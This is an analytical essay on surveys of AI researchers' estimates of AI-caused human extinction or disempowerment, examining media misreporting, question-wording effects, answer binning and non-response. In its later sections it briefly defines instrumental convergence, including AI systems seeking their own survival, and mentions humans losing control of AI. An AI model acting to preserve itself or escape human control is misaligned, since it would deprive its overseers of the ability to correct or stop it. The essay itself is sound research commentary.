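Even the accurate wording leaves out a lot. When the median is exactly 10 percent, "half of researchers give 10 percent or less" is equally true, and an editor who wanted a calmer headline could print that instead. A reader who had read the essay and then saw the 2023 figure in Scientific American, where half gave 5 percent or more, might think one of the two was wrong.

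The sentence also doesn't show how far apart the two halves are. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, 25 percent gave them zero, and only about a quarter fell in between. On the general question in 2023, the mean answer among the more worried half was at least 27 percent. People who shorten the sentence to "half of researchers give 10 percent" therefore understate the worried half's estimates and leave out the other half.

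### "At least 10 percent" or "more than 10 percent"?

In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues use "at least" and "more than" interchangeably. They write in the abstract that up to 51.4 percent of respondents gave "at least a 10% chance", and in the section on extinction that the same 51.4 percent gave "a greater than 10% chance". The difference matters because so many respondents answered exactly 10 percent.

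The second wording cannot be right for the control question. The question had 661 answers with a median of 10 percent, so the 331st answer in order was 10 percent, and at most 330 people (49.9 percent) can have answered more than that. But 51.4 percent of 661 is 340 people. They must be the people who answered 10 percent or more, and at least ten of them answered exactly 10 percent.

The same check doesn't settle the matter for the other two direct questions, because their median is 5 percent. In principle, 47 percent of people could have answered more than 10 percent on the general question. The chart in the preprint settles it, since it labels all the shares "10% or higher".

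The mistake remains in the peer-reviewed journal version, published in October 2025. Grace and colleagues write "at least" in the abstract, the discussion and the section on the overall effects of AI, where they describe the range from 41 to 51 percent as the share "assigning at least 10%". In the next section they again describe the same range as the share with "a greater than 10% chance", now with a figure for each question.

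AI Impacts made the same mistake when it announced the results. In a post on X on 4 January 2024, it wrote that "about a third to a half" of respondents gave "over 10%", though it used the correct wording, "10% or more", on its blog. DailyAI, a news site, reproduced the X post directly below its own summary, where it correctly wrote "at least a 10% chance".

The published summaries don't show how many people answered more than 10 percent, though anyone with the published data could count them. For the general question, the third quartile was probably 20, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 20 percent or more, and the share above 10 percent would be between 25 and 47 percent. If it is near the lower end, a journalist who writes "47 percent of researchers think the chance is greater than 10 percent" has nearly doubled the true figure.

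### Mistakes in the January 2024 coverage

AI Impacts released the 2023 results in early January 2024, and news sites reported them within days. Several made mistakes that are common when journalists report a range of probability estimates.

Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, written for IFLScience, called the 5 percent median a mean. A quick calculation would have shown the mistake. On the general question, 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and their answers alone add at least 4.7 points to the mean. For the mean to be only 5, nearly all of them would have had to answer exactly 10 and almost everyone else close to zero. Felton also quoted, in good faith, a passage from the preprint that has "greater than 10 percent", though the next sentence he quoted has "at least 10 percent".

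Another mistake is to report a threshold as a single estimate. The New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* says that 58 percent of the scientists "believe that there is a 5% chance" of extinction or another catastrophe. The figure comes from the "extremely bad" question, on which 57.8 percent of respondents gave 5 percent or more. Only 20 percent gave at least 5 percent but less than 10. The other 37.8 percent gave 10 percent or more, and one in ten of all respondents gave 25 percent or more.

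The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) fits the correct wording, "5% or greater", into a headline. Both newspapers also repeated Katja Grace's comment to New Scientist that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible" that advanced AI destroys humanity. The Examiner went on to quote her view that the general belief in a risk that is not tiny is "much more telling than the exact percentage risk", which is a good reason to report a threshold rather than a single figure.

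Writers also confuse a probability with a share of people. "The median researcher gives a 5 percent chance" can become "5 percent of researchers believe it will happen", which would make the worry a fringe opinion. In an online discussion of the 2022 survey, one participant wrote that a "median 10%" of researchers believed AI would cause the catastrophe, and another reader objected. The error is easy to miss without seeing the original, because both versions give a percentage and refer to researchers. It changes the meaning more than the other mistakes do, because it replaces a typical researcher who thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen with a small minority who are certain it will.

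Gizmodo began its article by reporting that a survey of leading AI scientists found a 5 percent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This attributes one number to all the researchers, who did not agree on one. The number also doesn't match the description, because the question about uncontrollable AI was the control question, and its median was 10 percent. Under a chart, Gizmodo added that "some researchers" gave at least 10 percent on this question; the actual share was 51 percent.

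The same article says that roughly half of the optimists (those who think good outcomes more likely than bad ones) gave a "non-zero possibility" of human extinction. In fact, 48 percent of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The share who gave more than zero must be larger, so a reader would overestimate how many optimists rule out catastrophe.

Gizmodo's headline mentions extinction but not disempowerment. Journalists make this omission more often than any outright error, presumably because "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" is long and hard to picture, although Scientific American mentioned both outcomes in one short sentence. None of the ESPAI questions separates the two, so a respondent who thinks that humans will survive under the permanent rule of machines, and that extinction is very unlikely, could honestly answer 20 percent.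 The Examiner wrote of an "extinction-level event", although its figure seems to come from the "extremely bad" question, where extinction is only an example.

Most of these mistakes made researchers look less worried than they were. Felton reported less than a third of the true mean, the Post's readers would think that most researchers gave 5 percent, and Gizmodo halved the median for the control question. Leaving out disempowerment makes researchers look more worried about extinction, because it presents the whole figure as a risk of extinction. The mistakes don't all favour one side of the debate, and haste is a more likely cause than bias.

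AI Impacts did better in its own publicity, apart from the "over 10%" in its blog post. The post kept the threshold and the range of shares, and its phrase "human extinction or similar" makes clear that the outcome is broader than extinction. The press release led with the median and added the mean. From both figures, readers can tell that a good many researchers gave answers far above the median. Readers of Gizmodo and the Examiner could not have worked that out.

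### Headlines from a few high answers

A newspaper can also report a figure from the upper tail. In November 2026 the Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause the end of humanity before 2050. It defined the end of humanity as extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, between 60 and 80 percent.

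The Swedish news service Omni's summary of the poll is now headlined *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are divided over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe"). Its web address still contains the 80 percent figure, which suggests that an earlier headline led with it. That figure is the top of a range given by three of the 50 people polled, all from the same university. Omni also reports that others in the poll considered the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak.

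A further group declined to give a number because they thought too little was known. Any median or mean would leave them out, which is a problem for anyone who wants a fairer headline than 80 percent. A headline such as "Researchers are divided" would at least include them.

Readers may also confuse the survey's 10 percent with an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. AI Impacts published its 2024 results, with their median of 10 percent, in the same month. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presented Hubinger's estimate as his own view, but a summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* credited it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic".

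## How much does the wording of the question change the answers?

In 2023, AI Impacts used four wordings to ask researchers about outcomes like human extinction, and the mean answer ranged from 9 to 19.4 percent. It assigned the three direct questions at random, so it is unlikely that one of them happened to reach a more pessimistic group.

The three direct questions differ by only a few words. The general question refers to "future AI advances", the control question replaces that phrase with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the 100-year question adds a time limit to the general one. For the older "extremely bad" item, respondents instead have to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes.

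| 2023 question | Mean (percent) | Gap to the general question (points) | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 16.2 | – | – |
| Control | 19.4 | +3.2 | 1.2 |
| 100-year | 14.4 | −1.8 | 1.1 |
| "Extremely bad" item | 9.0 | −7.2 | at most 0.9 |

### A part that seems likelier than the whole

The control question drew higher answers than the general question, as it had in 2022. Its mean was 19.4 percent and its median 10 percent, compared with 16.2 percent and 5 percent for the general question. Its answers should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction.

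Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two means. Its standard error is the square root of 23²/1,321 + 26²/661, or about 1.2 points, so the gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would turn up in fewer than one survey in a hundred. The 2022 round had a gap of 4.8 points in the same direction, but its samples were small, so that gap was only about 1.8 standard errors. Weighting the two rounds by their precision gives a gap of 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors.

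The doubled median is weaker evidence that wording matters than the gap between the means, although it looks more dramatic. This is because the shares of respondents who gave an estimate of 10 percent or more were 51 and 47 percent, less than two standard errors apart.

This doesn't show that any individual researcher was inconsistent, because nobody received both questions. Someone who answered 20 percent to the control question might have answered 25 percent to the general one. The inconsistency is between two random groups, since the group asked the general question should have given the higher average but gave the lower one. If AI Impacts had asked the same people both questions, many would probably have noticed the connection and adjusted their answers.

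Some respondents may also have taken the control question to mean "if humans cannot control AI, how likely is extinction?" Someone who read it that way could consistently give a higher answer to it than to the general question. The published figures don't show how many respondents did so.

If researchers think loss of control accounts for most of the danger, consistent answers to the two questions would be almost equal, and a small effect of the wording may be enough to reverse their order. Kauk asked language models to choose the most likely main cause of the catastrophe from four options, and 88 percent of their answers named loss of control. These answers are no substitute for researchers' own, but they do reflect what people have written about AI risk.

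### Why naming a cause can raise an estimate

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such reversals in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can lead to different probabilities. Each description *A* has some support *s*(*A*), meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *A* as against an alternative *B* is

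P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

If *A* covers two separate possibilities, *A*₁ and *A*₂, without mentioning them, the theory holds that *s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂), so the parts judged separately have at least as much total support as the whole. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated a 58 percent probability that a death was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73 percent.

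Tversky and Koehler gave two reasons why a more specific description can change people's estimates. It can remind them of possibilities they had overlooked, and it can make ones they already knew about more vivid. The phrase "future AI advances" leaves respondents to imagine how a catastrophe might happen, whereas "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gives a cause.

The inequality is consistent with the ESPAI result but does not imply it. It requires only that estimates for the parts add up to at least the estimate for the whole, while in ESPAI a single part drew higher estimates than the whole. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had reported the same stronger effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), among professional forecasters and planners at a 1982 conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic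 relations in the following year, and others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The typical estimate for the combination was more than three times as high, although the combination could not be more likely than the suspension alone.

The ESPAI answers to the general and control questions are inconsistent, and the data don't show whether to raise the general estimate or lower the control estimate. The higher control estimate is better considered if some researchers overlooked the possibility of people losing control of AI when they answered the general question, but the general estimate is better considered if the control question only made a familiar story more vivid.

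### Dividing 100 percent among five outcomes

The largest gap in the table is between the general question and the "extremely bad" item, but it has received less attention than the gap between the general and control questions. The "extremely bad" item drew a mean of 9 percent, 7.2 points below the general question. That difference is more than eight standard errors, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. The order is also odd, because "extremely bad" would seem to include extinction, and the item asks people to assume high-level machine intelligence, the kind of AI that makes extinction a worry. The general question makes no such assumption, so its answers should be lower unless researchers think AI is more dangerous without high-level machine intelligence than with it.

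Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a bias that could produce this gap in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They found that when people assign probabilities to a list of options, their answers tend to be biased towards an even split. They suggest that people start by treating all the options as equally likely and then adjust too little for what they know. The answers therefore depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. In their studies the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

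A researcher who has little idea what to answer may start from an even split across the possible outcomes. That is 20 percent on the older item, which lists five outcomes, and 50 percent on the general question, which asks only whether something will happen. Both starting points are far above what most respondents finally answered, so for anyone who believes the risk is small, this bias would inflate both answers, especially the answer to the general question.

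A rough calculation shows how strong the pull would have to be. Assume that both questions measure the same belief *q*, and that people report a weighted average of *q* and the even split, with weight *w* on the even split:

20*w* + (1 − *w*)*q* = 9

50*w* + (1 − *w*)*q* = 16.2

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 30*w* = 7.2, so *w* is 0.24 and *q* is about 5.5 percent. On these assumptions, researchers' own mean estimate would be about a third of the published 16.2 percent.

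The assumptions can't hold for everyone. With a weight of 0.24, even a person who thought extinction impossible would answer 12 percent to the general question, but at least half of the respondents answered 5 or less. The median is 5 for both questions, so the typical respondent shows little sign of a pull toward 50 percent. The pull could still strongly affect a minority, such as people who answer 50 because they have no idea. The figure of 5.5 percent is therefore an illustration and should not replace the survey result.

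Support theory predicts a gap in the same direction. In the general question, everything other than catastrophe is a single unnamed alternative. The older item spells that alternative out as four outcomes, from "extremely good" to moderately bad, which should make it seem more likely and lower the estimate for the worst outcome. Having to divide up the percentages may also lower that estimate, because a respondent who wants to give the worst outcome 60 percent has only 40 left for the other four, and may decide that 60 is too high after writing those numbers down. AI Impacts would have to randomly vary the number of options to separate these explanations.

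Partition dependence cannot explain the reversal between the control and general questions, because an even split would give 50 percent in both. The wording therefore seems to affect answers in at least two ways.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

Each direct question combines extinction with disempowerment, so an answer of 10 percent could mean a 9 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of disempowerment, or the reverse.

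AI Impacts chose the broader outcome to cover futures that effectively end humanity even if some people remain alive. It lists the resulting ambiguity among the survey's main weaknesses, and suspects that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the answers. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and AI researchers in conversation often seem more worried about things other than extinction. This evidence is thin, but AI Impacts has no obvious reason to play down its own headline result.

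Grace and colleagues note that answers to the "extremely bad" item are close to those for the direct questions. They suggest that most of the probability on "extremely bad" may therefore refer to extinction or comparable disempowerment rather than a milder disaster. The medians support this better than the means, which are 9 percent for "extremely bad" and 16.2 percent for a direct question. The comparison can't separate extinction from disempowerment, because both may count as "extremely bad".

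Bundling may explain part of the 7.2-point gap. A respondent who expects machines to take over all important decisions while people live comfortably might count this as permanent disempowerment but not as "extremely bad". That person could answer 30 percent to the general question and 5 percent to the older one without contradicting themselves.

The combined wording also leaves respondents to decide how much loss of power counts as "similarly" severe, so people who expect the same future can give very different numbers. The combined figure is useful to someone concerned with the worst outcomes in general, but it is only an upper limit for extinction alone. The organisers of the XPT avoided the problem by defining extinction more strictly, which is one reason not to compare the two sets of figures directly.

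### A limit of 100 years

The median answer was 5 percent for both questions, but the mean was 1.8 percentage points lower for the 100-year question than for the general one. A lower mean is logical, since the general question also covers catastrophes more than a century away, but the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, too small to be sure of. The share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more differed more clearly, at 47 percent for the general question and 41 percent for the 100-year question, or about 2.5 standard errors. The lowest answers also seem to have been lower for the 100-year question.

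Taken at face value, the means imply that researchers place almost nine tenths of the risk within the next hundred years. That is plausible, since their combined forecast gives high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047. But respondents may instead have paid little attention to the time limit. AI Impacts could test this by randomly assigning respondents to a question about 10, 30 or 100 years. If the answers hardly differed between the groups, inattention would be the likelier explanation.

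AI Impacts also uses the narrower questions to support its headline. If the median answer is at least 5 percent for the next hundred years, and at least 5 percent for loss of control alone, then the group's estimate of the risk from all causes over all time must be at least 5 percent, because that risk includes both narrower ones.

The argument works only if people answer consistently. Applied to the control question alone, it implies a median of at least 10 percent on the general question, but the people who received the general question gave a median of 5 percent. All the questions still directly support the claim that the median researcher sees a risk of at least 5 percent, but comparing narrow and broad questions adds less support than it seems to.

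### Answer bins at Harvard and odds of one in a million

In March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the general ESPAI question to the audience of a public event at Harvard University. They report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They changed the question so that respondents chose one of seven answer bins instead of typing a number, and were told to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".

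The bins were under 5 percent, 5–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80, 80–95 and above 95, each with a short description such as "roughly a coin flip" for the middle one. Kestin and Soares replaced each answer with the midpoint of its bin. Only two of the seven bins lie below 20 percent, the range that contains most of the researchers' answers. If the audience's answers had been spread evenly over the seven bins, the mean would have been exactly 50 percent, and the actual mean before the event was 50.5 percent.

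That match doesn't show that people chose at random, because the 89 people who completed both surveys had come to hear Soares discuss his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so high answers were to be expected. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection and also mention the added assumption and the bins as possible reasons for the difference from ESPAI. A respondent who expects governments to step in before AI becomes too dangerous can give a low answer to the ESPAI question for that reason, but the Harvard wording rules it out. Without a comparison group that typed in numbers, nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

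Sorting answers into bins could by itself have changed the ESPAI median. In 2023, the median answer to the general question was exactly 5 percent, which belongs in the 5–20 bin. Under the Harvard method, the median would have become 12.5 percent even if every researcher's estimate had stayed the same. Adjoining bins also share their edges, so someone who believed 20 percent could choose either 5–20 or 20–40, and many researchers answer with round numbers like these. At the bottom of the scale, someone who thinks extinction is impossible and someone who gives it a 4 percent chance both count as 2.5 percent.

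Wide bins can also exaggerate a change over time. After the event, the Harvard median rose from 50 to 70 percent because the middle answer was now one bin higher, while the mean rose by 6.4 points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same bin as before, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

Changing the question had a far larger effect on members of the public in an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), which Grace and colleagues describe. College graduates estimated existential risks from AI. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people asked the ordinary question. Because the examples and the answer format changed together, we can't tell which mattered more.

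AI Impacts doubts that something similar explains its 5 percent median. A respondent who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1. Many respondents also answered 10 percent or much more, and these answers can hardly all be misreported tiny numbers. AI Impacts concedes that many of the answers of 0 and 1 percent might stand for small fractions of a percent, but correcting them would barely change the median or the mean.

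This is a good answer to the suspicion that people rounded up, but a weaker one to the possibility that the percentage scale led people with no settled view to give higher numbers, as the lightning example may have led to lower ones. AI Impacts also points out that the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable machines give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than their colleagues'. AI researchers also have more mathematical training than most graduates, which may make them somewhat less susceptible to the effect.

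Even so, the format of a question can change researchers' own forecasts considerably. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was to arrive by given years, and asked others for the years by which its probability of arriving would reach given levels. The combined forecast put an even chance 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second. They also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast put an even chance of this at 2116, compared with 2047 for doing every task, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job. The two sets of questions also differ in their lead-in and instructions, so wording may not explain the whole 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues treat these effects as evidence that the forecasts, even when combined,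 are not an accurate guide to the future.

### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

All four ESPAI questions mention extinction. In the survey for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues let researchers name their own concerns. In June and July 2024, they surveyed researchers who had written AI-related preprints and received 4,260 usable responses. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, putting some answers into as many as three. They categorised 3.4 percent of the answers, from about 126 people, as existential risk.

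This is consistent with a median of 5 or 10 percent. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent may be certain that AI will write misinformation, and reasonably name that as the one main worry. All 3,718 could have put the risk of extinction at 10 percent without any of them naming it as their main worry.

It is also misleading to judge the 3.4 percent for existential risk against 100 percent, because answers varied so much that even the most common category, malicious use, reached only 10.6 percent. Misuse followed with 9.9 percent, misinformation with 8.8 and jobs with 7.1. The ranking partly depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers. They counted alignment and control (whether AI systems act on human values and stay under human control) separately, at 4.0 percent, and disempowerment at 1.0. Adding these two categories to existential risk would give up to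 8.4 percent, about the same as misinformation. Not everyone who mentions alignment is thinking of extinction, so 3.4 percent is the safer figure for existential risk, and 8.4 percent is a generous upper limit for the three categories together.

People answering an open question tend to name whatever comes to mind first, while a closed question can draw an opinion from people who rarely think about the subject. In 2024, 46 percent of ESPAI respondents had substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals, but they were rating a list and could express concern about every item. The London survey allowed each person only one main worry.

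O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of ESPAI undermines the value of its findings, because asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other concerns. Their own survey usefully corrects any suggestion that extinction is AI researchers' main worry. They also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence, but the question about worries can't establish that, and another result from the same survey suggests otherwise. When asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 51 percent agreed and 24 percent disagreed, though the survey didn't define the term.

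### Does asking about extinction promote the idea?

Some researchers object to the ESPAI questions altogether. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in 2024 that questions framed this way inherently promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. He was invited to take part in the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

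Dietterich objected in particular to questions that ask people to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist, since not every researcher accepts that. This is a fair criticism of the "extremely bad" item, but it doesn't explain the best-known figures, because the direct questions don't include that assumption and their answers were higher. Van Erven's complaint applies to the general question, which doesn't specify a mechanism. The control question at least includes a cause, and its answers were the highest, so a more specific survey might not have produced lower estimates.

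Katja Grace replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In its later FAQ, AI Impacts relies on the similar medians of its four questions. That similarity doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because all four questions mention extinction, and any effect of mentioning it would apply to them all.

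Respondents who saw no danger could answer 0, and at least one in twenty of those who received the general question gave 0 or a figure close to it. But people with no firm opinion may take the question itself as a sign that experts consider extinction a serious possibility.

AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. AI Impacts chose that half at random, so comparing the two halves' answers would show whether thinking about ordinary problems first changes the estimates. It would not show the effect of mentioning extinction, because nearly all respondents had already seen extinction used as an example in the older item before they reached the direct questions at the end of the survey.

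## Who gives the very low and very high answers, and who did not answer?

Some researchers answered 0 to the general question in 2023, and others answered 70 percent or more. Some of these people had probably thought about the matter for years, while others may have entered a number just to fill in the answer. ESPAI takes a typical respondent about 16 minutes and covers many topics besides extinction.

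### What an answer of 0 can mean

A respondent who answers 0 may believe that AI cannot cause extinction or disempowerment. Taken literally, a probability of 0 means that no future evidence could change their mind, and few scientists would claim that about any forecast. More often, the respondent probably means a chance too small to bother with, such as one in a million. Some may also answer 0 in protest because they think the question makes no sense.

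Some questions are more likely than others to collect answers from people who object to them. Respondents who objected to the direct questions about extinction could skip them. But everyone who saw the older item about "extremely bad" outcomes answered it, and Grace and colleagues explain that this was probably because the survey did not let them continue otherwise. A researcher who doubted that high-level machine intelligence would ever exist still had to divide 100 percent among the five outcomes, and could have put all of it on the neutral one. In 2023, up to 36 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome 0, but some of them may have been rejecting the premise rather than the danger.

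Whether a respondent uses 0 to mean "impossible" or "negligible" hardly affects the mean. Zeros entered in protest matter more, because they are not estimates and should be excluded. If one respondent in ten typed 0 in protest, excluding them would raise the 2023 mean from 16.2 to 18 percent.

### What an answer of 50 can mean

In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who answer 50 percent are using it like the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", to say that they don't know rather than that the event is as likely as not. The sign of this is a spike at 50, with far fewer answers at 40 or 60.

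The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied rounding more generally in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), using a large survey of older Americans. They used each person's answers to many questions to estimate how coarsely that person rounds, then treated each answer as a range. If someone only ever answers 0, 50 or 100, their 50 could mean anything from about 25 to 75. If someone also uses figures such as 35 and 60, their 50 probably means something close to 50.

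The published ESPAI summaries do not give the number of researchers who answered exactly 50, although anyone can count them in the public data. For the general question in 2023, their share cannot be much above 21 percent, because 47 percent of respondents answered 10 or more and one in twenty answered at least 70, so a larger share of 50s would push the mean above the reported 16.2. The table shows how the mean would change, for several possible shares, if an analyst left these people out or if all of them really meant 25 or 75 percent.

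| Share who answered exactly 50 | Mean without them | Mean if they meant 25 | Mean if they meant 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 14.8 | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| 8 percent | 13.3 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 16 percent | 9.8 | 12.2 | 20.2 |

So the answers of 50 could account for much of the gap between the mean and the median, but removing them would probably leave the median at 5. If 8 percent of respondents answered 50, removing them would lower the median only if more than 46 percent of the original respondents had answered less than 5. On the "extremely bad" item, which drew lower answers overall, 42 percent did.

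An analyst who removes answers of 50 percent because they may mean "no idea" should apply the same test to answers of zero, since some of those may also come from people without an estimate. If 8 percent of respondents gave each answer, removing both groups would lower the mean only to 14.5 percent. Removing just one group is suspect because the analyst can predict which way it will move the result.

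Some evidence suggests that part of the upper tail is noise. High answers are much rarer on the "extremely bad" item than on the general question, and someone with no opinion would have no particular reason to give 50% to one of five outcomes. The earlier explanations for that gap, such as the pull of an even split, would produce the same pattern. But nearly all respondents answered both kinds of question, so the public data allow a direct check. A researcher who answered 50% to the general question and 40% to the "extremely bad" item probably has a considered view, while one who answered 50% and then 2% may not.

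### What distinguishes high answers from low ones

Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median answer of 9 percent on the direct questions, while those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5 percent. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because very few people answer 9 percent and many answer 5 or 10. A median of 9 means that the middle of the group's answers fell between those two common values. About half of the group must have answered 10 percent or more, compared with 47 percent of all respondents.

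Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference, which cannot be right as printed. In one appendix table, 71 percent of those who had thought more about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought less. But the next table lists the first group's median for the same outcome as 5 percent, and it would have to be above 10 if 71 percent had answered above 10. The two percentages also imply that about 1,000 people in these groups answered above 10 percent, while only about 1,030 in the entire survey answered 10 percent or more. Almost none of the many respondents who had thought about the subject a moderate amount could then have given such an answer.

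Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. Thinking about a risk may lead people to take it more seriously, but people who are already worried also have more reason to think about it, as Grace and colleagues point out.

Other characteristics made less difference. Researchers in universities and in industry both had a median of 5 percent on the direct questions. The median was 10 percent among those who took their first degree in Asia and 5 percent among those who took it in North America or Europe. Women tended to assign lower probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

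The appendix gives the share of respondents at different career stages who put at least 5 percent on an extremely bad outcome. It was 57.8 percent among all respondents, 59 percent among those with over 1,000 citations and 56.3 percent among those with over 10,000. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. But the share fell somewhat with years in the field, to 54.4 percent after five years, 51.4 percent after ten and 48 percent after twenty. Since fewer than half of the twenty-year group answered 5 percent or more, their median must have been below 5 percent. The appendix doesn't give the size of this group, so the decline may be due to chance.

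In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked whether sceptics know the arguments they reject. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. The participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, and four from ordinary machine learning. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

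Many respondents did not know AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, including their own survival. For this term, 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract says that 21 percent "had heard of" it, which understates how widely known it is. People who knew the safety ideas were usually more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the other respondents.

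The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5 percent of the differences in opinion. Part of the correlation may come from the AI safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship. They know the vocabulary from their work, which they chose because they were worried. Field compares them with academics and industry staff, but the group apparently consisted of seven people, since its published mean scores are all multiples of one seventh.

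Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. A small experiment in the same survey gives this idea little support. Participants read a randomly assigned text, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. But a short excerpt teaches readers little about safety research, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

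Field did not ask for probabilities, so the results are only indirect evidence about who answers 0 or 70 percent. They do show that a worried person and a sceptic can be hard to tell apart. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

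### Those who started and stopped

In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered any ESPAI question finished the survey. AI Impacts uses this to argue that sceptics did not leave in disgust when they reached the questions about extinction. In the worst case it considers, the least worried 5 percent leave early and the least worried 5 percent of the others skip the question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still a 5 percent risk.

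This is convincing for 2023, but it doesn't cover the 2022 round, in which only 536 of the 738 respondents, or 73 percent, finished. The well-known "half of researchers" claim comes from that round. If everyone who dropped out would have answered less than 10 percent, the share answering 10 percent or more on the control question would have been about 37 percent instead of half. That assumption is extreme, since people abandon long surveys for many reasons, but the 2022 figures are still less secure than the later ones.

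Another 492 people, about 15 percent of those who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to give an answer, and only the third page mentions extinction. A few may have left because of that mention.

### Those who never replied

Non-response is a much larger gap, since about 90 percent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. The response rate for 2023 was 15 percent, or 14 percent if the 1,607 addresses that did not work are counted. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent and the expected rate for surveys sent to over 20,000 people was about 10 percent. ESPAI's response rates were normal or good by that standard, but its sample may still be unrepresentative.

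AI Impacts tried to attract respondents regardless of their opinions. In 2023 it offered $50 to one trial group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied far more often, so AI Impacts then offered $50 to everyone. It also sent at least four reminders. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it included the organisers' names and links to earlier rounds, so recipients who looked into these could have worked out that the survey would ask about risk.

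Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the people contacted overall, and researchers in Asia were 84 percent as likely. Few of these characteristics were associated with different answers, so correcting for most of them would change little. But correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would make the results more pessimistic, because researchers who studied in Asia gave higher estimates.

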